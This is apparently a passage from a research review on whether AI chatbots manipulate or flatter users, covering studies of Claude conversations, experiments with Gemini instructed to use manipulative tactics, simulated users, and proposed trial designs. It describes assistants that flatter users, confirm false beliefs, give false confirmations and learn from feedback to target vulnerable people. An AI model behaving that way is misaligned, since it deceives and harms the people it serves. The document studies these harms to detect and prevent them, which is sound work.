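The researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values or what they did next. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were more common in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three outcomes, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was under 1% for software development, the largest category.

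Signs that harm had actually happened were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it immediately. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to return and say so.

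Whether any of this was manipulation is debatable. The people usually asked for what they got, including verdicts on their partners and ready-made messages, and they seldom pushed back. Confirming a delusion meets the working definition because it exploits a weakness against the person's interests, but drafting a message on request often doesn't meet it.

In the separate sample of rated conversations, those with potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when people had acted on the advice and regretted it.

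This looks like the difference between immediate and hindsight ratings in the shopping trial, but the evidence is weaker. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, some of which contained signs that harm had already occurred, rather than asking the same people to rate again later. They used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify harmful actions and judgements. People who express regret in a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, so the low ratings are partly a result of the method.

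People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A developer who waited to collect ratings in hindsight would gain little in such cases, because people who still hold a false belief don't recognise the harm.

People did not rate more careful replies for comparison. Conversations about relationships might also earn more approval than conversations about broken code, regardless of what the chatbot says, but the researchers found the same pattern within different topics, which makes topic a less likely explanation.

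Developers rarely train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a reward model that learns which of two replies is better. It had been trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that take over a person's judgement, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to select the best reply from groups of different sizes. Its scores have more influence on the selection when the group is larger, so if it scored harmful replies higher, they should have become more common among the selected replies as the groups grew.

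They stayed about as common as before. A standard preference model apparently removes most of the incentive in the raw ratings without adding a penalty. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction. Still, it suggests that the incentive an assistant faces depends heavily on how the developer processes people's feedback before using it.

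### Experiments with a model told to manipulate

To test how manipulation affects people, which evidence about ratings can't show, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The manipulator was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose behavior came from its instructions. The researchers had not trained it on anyone's feedback, so the experiments are evidence about whether manipulation's effects transfer to real people, but not about whether people's feedback rewards manipulation.

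Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They stated their view, learned more, and stated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three sources of information:

1. Cards with arguments that favoured one side.
2. A conversation with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive.
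3. A conversation with Gemini, which had the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The table covers people who started on the side opposite the one the cards or Gemini promoted, and gives the share who changed sides.

| Topic | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
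| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Conversation changed the views of many more people than cards did on policy and finance. In the finance task, it also affected what people did with money that was real, or that they believed was real. After the cards, 52% of participants staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% after talking to Gemini. On the other two topics, the differences in spending were small enough to be due to chance.

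Conversations with Gemini differ from the cards in more than manipulation, since they can also answer a person's own questions. Comparing the two Gemini conditions isolates the effect of manipulation, and the results are uneven. On policy, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of messages containing a manipulative tactic, from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the small rise in people who changed sides could easily be chance. The same goes for finance. On health, the instruction made a real difference of about 14 points, though Gemini without that instruction did no better than the cards, and participants found it repetitive.

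Appeals to fear or guilt even seemed to backfire, as people whose conversations included them were less likely to move towards Gemini's side. People were more likely to move when the conversation included attacks on an out-group or doubts about other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

There is good evidence that a model with a hidden goal can change real people's beliefs, and sometimes their spending. The evidence that emotional pressure strengthens these effects is patchy. Deception about facts that people can't check, as in the shopping trial, had a much clearer effect. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and America on most measures, so an effect found in one population may not hold in another.

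### The synthetic conversations

Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk about public policy with language models playing the participants. They instructed these simulated participants to be well or poorly informed, and inclined to accept or resist what Gemini told them. Another model then counted manipulative tactics in Gemini's messages, as it had for the human conversations.

| Gemini's instructions | Messages with a manipulative tactic, to people | To simulated people |
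|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |

In both sets of conversations, explicit instructions made manipulation about three times as common, and the main tactics were fear, guilt and attacks on an out-group. But manipulation rates were more than twice as high with simulated people. The researchers think this is because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. Another possible reason is that the researchers could give Gemini more aggressive instructions in the simulated conversations, since there was no real person to protect.

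The exact rates are uncertain because the model that counted the tactics was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones. Still, counting errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between simulated users and real people, and PRISM-X also found that the same models were more sycophantic with simulated users. A simulation may be good for ranking conditions but poor for estimating how often a model will misbehave with people.

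The researchers did not measure whether the simulated people changed their minds, so nobody can tell from these experiments whether a tactic that works on a simulated voter also works on a real one.

It is also unclear how much they reveal about a model that has learned to manipulate from feedback. Such a model would use whatever had raised its ratings, which in Williams and colleagues' experiments was mostly encouragement, agreement and hiding bad news. The eight tactics counted here are closer to high-pressure selling and don't include flattery. People may welcome agreement even if they resist being frightened into a decision.

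### Whether deployed models target vulnerable people

None of this evidence shows that a deployed model has learned to pick out vulnerable users and treat them worse. To show that, researchers would need to find that a model gives vulnerable people more harmful replies than it gives others who make the same request, and that it learned to do so from feedback.

The study of Claude comes closest to the first part. The more vulnerable people seemed, the more often their conversations had the potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. But vulnerable people ask for different things. Someone in a crisis is more likely to ask whether to leave a partner than to ask for help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic attributes these patterns mostly to people who repeatedly seek guidance on emotional decisions, according to its summary of the study. A chatbot that treated everyone alike could therefore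 produce the same correlation. The study also did not trace any of Claude's behaviour to training on thumbs-up data.

Both the potential for harm and signs of vulnerability in the rated conversations rose over the year to late 2025. A model learning to exploit vulnerable people could explain this, but so could people becoming more willing to confide in chatbots, or a change in who leaves ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

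The sycophantic GPT-4o flattered users so widely that the general public noticed within days, which is the opposite of targeting particular users. The only hint of anything more selective is OpenAI's remark about memory, but stored notes could worsen the effects of sycophancy even if the model hadn't learned whom to flatter.

The personalised model in PRISM-X had a code for each participant, learned from that person's own ratings, so it could have learned which people reward flattery and targeted them. It earned only slightly higher ratings than the model trained on everyone's ratings. The main analysis of sycophancy grouped the two trained models together, so it does not show whether the personalised model flattered some people more than others.

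Some evidence suggests that vulnerable people would reward validation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. Others in a similar position did not, including one person with health anxiety who complained that ChatGPT agreed with everything and gave illness statistics that made the anxiety worse. Forum posts are not ratings, but they suggest that a model would need to tell these two groups apart for flattering vulnerable people to be rewarded.

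The lack of evidence for targeting is only mildly reassuring, because most of these studies would have missed targeting if it occurred. If only a small minority of gameable users received harmful replies, average ratings and sycophancy scores would hardly change. PRISM-X did not compare vulnerable participants with others, and Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable people, companionship and mental health to future work.

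## Studies that could settle the question

None of these experiments let people talk freely with an assistant that had learned to manipulate simulated users. Four further studies could fill this and other gaps.

| Study | Question | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator swap | Do assistants trained on different simulated users manipulate people? | Behaviour and effect |
| Paired replies | Who gives manipulative replies higher ratings than honest ones? | Incentive, with some evidence on effect |
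| Refitted simulators | What does an assistant learn from simulated users who rate as people do? | Incentive |
| Log audit | Do assistants in public use treat vulnerable people worse? | Behaviour, and possibly incentive |

### Swapping the simulator

Suh and colleagues supply the template, with one change: the simulated user would have to give the ratings, so that the assistant has something to gain by manipulating it. The trial could run as follows:

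1. Train copies of one assistant to make bookings, each with a different simulated user: a role-playing one like Williams and colleagues', a fine-tuned one and a mixture of several. Train each copy more than once, in case a single run turns out oddly.
2. Train one more copy to report correctly whether the booking succeeded. If this copy misleads people as often as the others, the simulated ratings are not to blame.
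3. Assign each participant at random to one of these assistants or to the untrained one. Participants type whatever they like and try to reserve a seat at an invented event, with a small bonus for a valid reservation. The booking tool fails half the time.
4. Participants decide whether to rely on the assistant or fill in a slow form themselves, then rate the assistant. They learn whether the reservation exists and rate it again.

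Researchers could count false confirmations without a judge model by comparing the chat with the tool's record. The share of people who skip the form after a false confirmation would measure its effect. The two ratings would show whether people still approve after they discover that the confirmation was false, as in RLHS.

The study would also have to drop the side-by-side replies used in Suh and colleagues' trial, because seeing an honest reply next to a false one would reveal the lie. Each participant should therefore meet only one assistant, even though this requires more people. Nobody should take part twice. Liang and colleagues barred repeat participants because a bad experience could affect someone's view of the next chatbot.

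Testing for flattery would require a different task, and writing would suit it. Suh and colleagues chose writing because most people can do it and it avoids the private information that people bring to open-ended chats, such as personal emails. In a manipulation trial, participants could show the assistant a draft and then decide whether to submit it or keep working. Independent graders would mark the submissions, and participants' bonuses would depend on those marks. An assistant that had learned to flatter would tell people to submit too soon.

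### Paired replies

Researchers can find out what people reward without training a model. They would write an honest and a manipulative reply to each message, matched for length and friendliness so that neither has an advantage in style. Each participant would see one reply from each pair, but would see both kinds during the session. Participants would rate each reply, make a choice, learn the outcome and rate the reply again. An optional thumbs-up button should come before the compulsory rating, because a company that trains on user feedback gets it only from users who choose to give it.

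For participant *i*, let

$$\Delta_i = \text{average rating of manipulative replies} - \text{average rating of honest replies}$$

If the average Δ across all participants is positive, their feedback rewards manipulating everyone. If the average is negative but some people reliably have a positive Δ, feedback rewards manipulation only when an assistant can identify those people. The study would therefore measure *G* and *L*, the gains and losses in the earlier calculation about cues. If participants also wrote their own opening messages, researchers could check whether anything in them predicts Δ.

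The word "reliably" matters because ratings are noisy. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and favours the manipulative reply in 20% of comparisons, at random. With four comparisons each, 2.7% of people would favour it at least three times by chance, and they could be mistaken for a gameable minority. With ten comparisons, fewer than one person in 10,000 would favour it eight times or more. It is safer still to identify the apparent minority using half of each person's comparisons and confirm the result with the other half.

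Fixed replies let researchers see how people respond to exactly the same lie, which is impossible when each conversation develops differently. But a study with fixed replies can't show what a model would learn or how it would behave.

### Refitted simulators

Researchers could replace the script in the therapy-talk experiment with ratings from the paired-reply study. They would fit simulated users to these ratings, include gameable users in the same proportion as in the real population, and repeat the original training.

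Most of the parts needed for such a study already exist. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes adjusting a model slightly and separately for each real person, using that person's own dialogues and no handwritten profile. It also keeps whole sessions out of the training data so that a judge can compare the simulator's next message with the one the person really sent. Phan and colleagues had 2,155 conversations to learn from, accompanied by users' own explanations. Naous and colleagues trained assistants on a simulated user's running assessments, and every trained version did better than the original on a test of ordinary helpfulness.

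A simulator needs a description of the user it plays, and inferring that description from finished conversations can make its predictions about a new assistant wrong. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two items, one that 80% of users buy when an assistant recommends it and another that 20% buy when it is recommended. An old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. Researchers label those conversations by outcome and train a simulator to follow the labels. A new assistant that always recommends the better item should sell to 80% of users, but the simulated users still buy only 50% of the time, because the labels depend partly on what the old assistant recommended.

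A label such as "easily misled" has the same defect if it comes from a finished chat, since the person may look easily misled only because the old assistant lied to them. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using traits fixed before the conversation and letting moods such as frustration develop from turn to turn. A participant's Δ from an earlier session would be a suitable trait. Researchers could then use Lin and colleagues' control questions to check that a simulated person stays the same person whether the reply is honest or manipulative.

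A harder problem is that the assistant changes as it trains, and Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic throughout. If the assistant develops a kind of flattery that no participant has rated, the simulated rating is a guess. Researchers could periodically pause training, remove anything dangerous from the assistant's new replies, and have people rate the rest.

If the assistant learned to target gameable users again, critics could no longer attribute this to the script. If it did not, the cues might have been too weak, the gains too small or the training too short. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could add an obvious cue, such as the red and blue belongings, and see whether targeting returned.

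### An audit of real conversations

None of these studies shows how assistants in public use behave. To find out, a provider or an outside assessor has to examine logs of real conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that outsiders who test a model with their own messages may never supply the cues that trigger its bad behaviour.

A simple comparison of vulnerable and other users would mislead, because the two groups ask for different things. Assessors could instead replay real requests. They would take a message, prepare one version with signs of vulnerability in the stored notes or earlier conversation and one without, and collect the model's replies to both. No user would see these replies. Doing this with the model from before and after training on user feedback would help show where any difference came from. If *h* is the rate of harmful replies, the change to look for is

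$$D = \big(h_{\text{vulnerable}} - h_{\text{other}}\big)_{\text{after}} - \big(h_{\text{vulnerable}} - h_{\text{other}}\big)_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose harmful replies rise from 3% to 9% when users show signs of vulnerability and from 2% to 3% when they don't. *D* is the difference between those increases, 6 − 1 = 5 percentage points. The study has to count harmful replies, not just different ones, because an assistant should answer someone in crisis differently. To show that feedback caused the change, the provider would also have to retrain the model without the feedback and keep everything else the same.

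The rarity of vulnerable users is much less of an obstacle in an audit of conversation logs than in a trial. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in harmful replies from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 conversations with vulnerable users and as many with other users. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, so a sample of 700,000, less than half the size of theirs, would be enough. But logs seldom record what people did next, so an audit provides little evidence of how the replies affected them.

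### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 20% of people make a harmful choice after talking with the untrained assistant, and researchers want to detect a rise to 40% with the trained one. They want 80% power, meaning that a real rise of this size would show up four times in five, and a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a false alarm one time in twenty. The number of people in each group is roughly

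$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6\big]}{(0.4 - 0.2)^2} \approx 78$$

Slightly different formulas give up to 82, so about 80 people per group is enough. If the effect occurs only in gameable people, all 160 participants have to be gameable. If such people make up 2% of the population, researchers would need to screen 8,000 people (160 ÷ 0.02) to find them.

That assumes a perfect screening test. Suppose the test catches 80% of gameable people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about a quarter of those flagged would be gameable, so the average rise among them would shrink from 20 points to about 5. Detecting a rise that small would take about 1,100 people per group, and researchers would have to screen about 35,000 people to find that many. A more accurate test could therefore greatly reduce the recruiting needed, even if it took a few more minutes per person.

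### Consent, protection and debriefing

Researchers running a trial of deception can ask participants for permission to mislead them, even though they can't tell them exactly what will happen. US federal rules exempt some "benign behavioral interventions" on adults from most requirements (eCFR). The intervention must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have lasting ill effects, and researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. If it involves deception about the research, participants must agree beforehand that they may be misled or kept unaware. The reasoning, according to the federal advisory committee SACHRP, is that an ethics board's review adds little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance (*Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention*, 2017).

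A false confirmation for an invented event could plausibly qualify for less than full ethics review, but a conversation that encourages someone to drink would need at least full review. *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, guidance from Brigham Young University's ethics board, requires researchers to justify the deception, show that the alternatives are inadequate, keep risks low, debrief people and respond if anyone becomes distressed.

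Asking participants for permission tells them they may be misled. They will probably check what they are told more carefully, so the trial may understate how well manipulation works on people who suspect nothing. Every group should get the same warning to keep the comparison fair, but a small effect would still be hard to interpret because the warning might have reduced it.

Participants who are easy to manipulate need more protection. Researchers should not recruit people in crisis to find them, since the paired-reply study can identify such adults by their reactions to trivial lies. Some participants will still be lonely or unwell without saying so, and a trained assistant's harmful behavior may spread to other topics, as it did in Williams and colleagues' models. A filter should therefore check each reply before the participant sees it. If the filter blocks a reply, researchers can send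 a safe one instead and still record the blocked reply as an attempt at manipulation.

Milder tasks can keep the mechanism while removing most of the danger:

| Original situation | Milder version | Mechanism kept |
|---|---|---|
| A flight that was never booked | A seat at an invented event | The user can't see the failure |
| Encouragement to steal or take drugs | Encouragement to submit a weak draft | The user hears what they hoped to hear |
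| Advice to skip a dose of medicine | Advice to skip a practice round before a quiz | The assistant leaves out a risk |
| Praise for extreme politics | Agreement with a wrong answer to a trivia question | The user likes to be agreed with |

Akbulut and colleagues took this approach because, they argue, causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. They used invented supplements, funds and charities, with bonuses of a few dollars at most. They also stopped participants in the policy task from leaving the browser window, so that nobody could look up the charities. That made sense for protecting the cover story, but a booking trial should let people check what they are told, since that is how real travellers would catch a lie.

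For their debriefing, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' studies watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it. A debriefing can also produce data. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a trial of on-screen warnings about manipulative tactics, participants said what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve, then learned about its hidden incentive and judged its advice again. This second judgement differs somewhat from a hindsight rating, because someone who hears that researchers told an assistant to manipulate them may be angry about that, whereas a real customer only finds out that the booking does not exist. A trial should reveal the outcome, collect the hindsight rating, and only then explain the deception.

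Audits raise a privacy question. US rules allow researchers to study existing records without consent if they record the information so that nobody can readily identify the people in it, and do not contact those people or try to re-identify them. Removing names may not be enough, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses to chatbots in detail.

### Why the original experiment had no human trial

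Williams and colleagues give several reasons for using simulated users instead of real people. Releasing each new version of the model to people and collecting their feedback would have been very expensive, and might have been unethical in settings such as drug use. They also cite Wen and colleagues' trial with readers and programmers, which found similar effects at lower stakes. They consider that trial a conservative guide because annotators should be harder to game than users. Finally, they rely on the argument about a small minority of users.

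The ethical reason is sound for the study they ran. Nobody should train a model by having it talk to people who are trying to stay off drugs. But that reason only rules out training on people in dangerous situations, and later studies have shown how much researchers can learn without doing that. Liang and colleagues obtained ethics approval and paid each participant $1.10 for about five minutes. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people rated their options before and after talking with an assistant. Assistants with hidden aims moved people towards harmful options, and giving those assistants a set of established manipulation strategies made no further difference. Akbulut and colleagues then showed that researchers can run such experiments with thousands of people in several countries.

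Cost is less of an obstacle to trials of finished models or fixed replies. At Liang and colleagues' rate, screening 8,000 people would cost $8,800 before fees. Screening 35,000 would cost about $38,000, which is a lot for a small team but very little for a company with millions of users.

Wen and colleagues' trial is a poor substitute for a test with users. It did not look for targeting, and critics have since disputed how the reading models were trained. It may also overstate the effect on users, who, unlike annotators, know their own affairs, can take their time, and may find out what happened before they leave a rating.

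### What different results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Assistants from every simulator mislead people more than the untrained one does | The behaviour transfers and does not depend on one simulator's quirks |
| Only the role-playing simulator's assistant misleads its own simulated user, and it is honest with people | The behaviour was a simulator artefact |
| Assistants mislead people, who check and choose as they otherwise would | The behaviour transfers without the effect |
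| People rate manipulative replies higher at first and lower in hindsight | The incentive depends on when the developer collects ratings |
| Most people prefer honest replies, but a few reliably prefer manipulative ones | Gameable users exist, and targeting them depends on cues |
| Refitted simulators produce targeting again | Real preferences are enough to teach it, if the simulators are accurate |
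| In the audit, *D* is well above zero | The model became worse for vulnerable people over that period of training |

Combined results could be more informative than any single one. If the assistants were honest with people but the paired replies showed a strong incentive to lie, training on simulated users would look harmless, but training on real feedback would still be dangerous.

A finding of no difference needs the most careful interpretation, because a study can miss harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of people are gameable, and a manipulative assistant raises their rate of harmful choices from 20% to 40% without affecting anyone else. In a general sample, the rate would rise only from 20% to 20.4%. A trial would need about 158,000 people per group to detect this reliably. With 1,000 per group, it would miss the increase about 94% of the time.

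A trial with 1,000 people per group could miss even the worst case. If the assistant led every gameable person to make the harmful choice, the overall rate of that choice would rise by only 1.6 percentage points, while the margin of error is about 3.5 points. Such a trial could show that the assistant is safe for the average user and still provide almost no evidence about the people most at risk.

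Finding no difference among people already identified as gameable would be much better evidence of safety. If 20% of each group of 80 made the harmful choice, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, which rules out a rise to 40% but not to 30%. The result would also apply only to mild tasks and short conversations. Someone who resists a stranger's bad advice about a quiz might still take bad advice from a chatbot they have confided in for a year.
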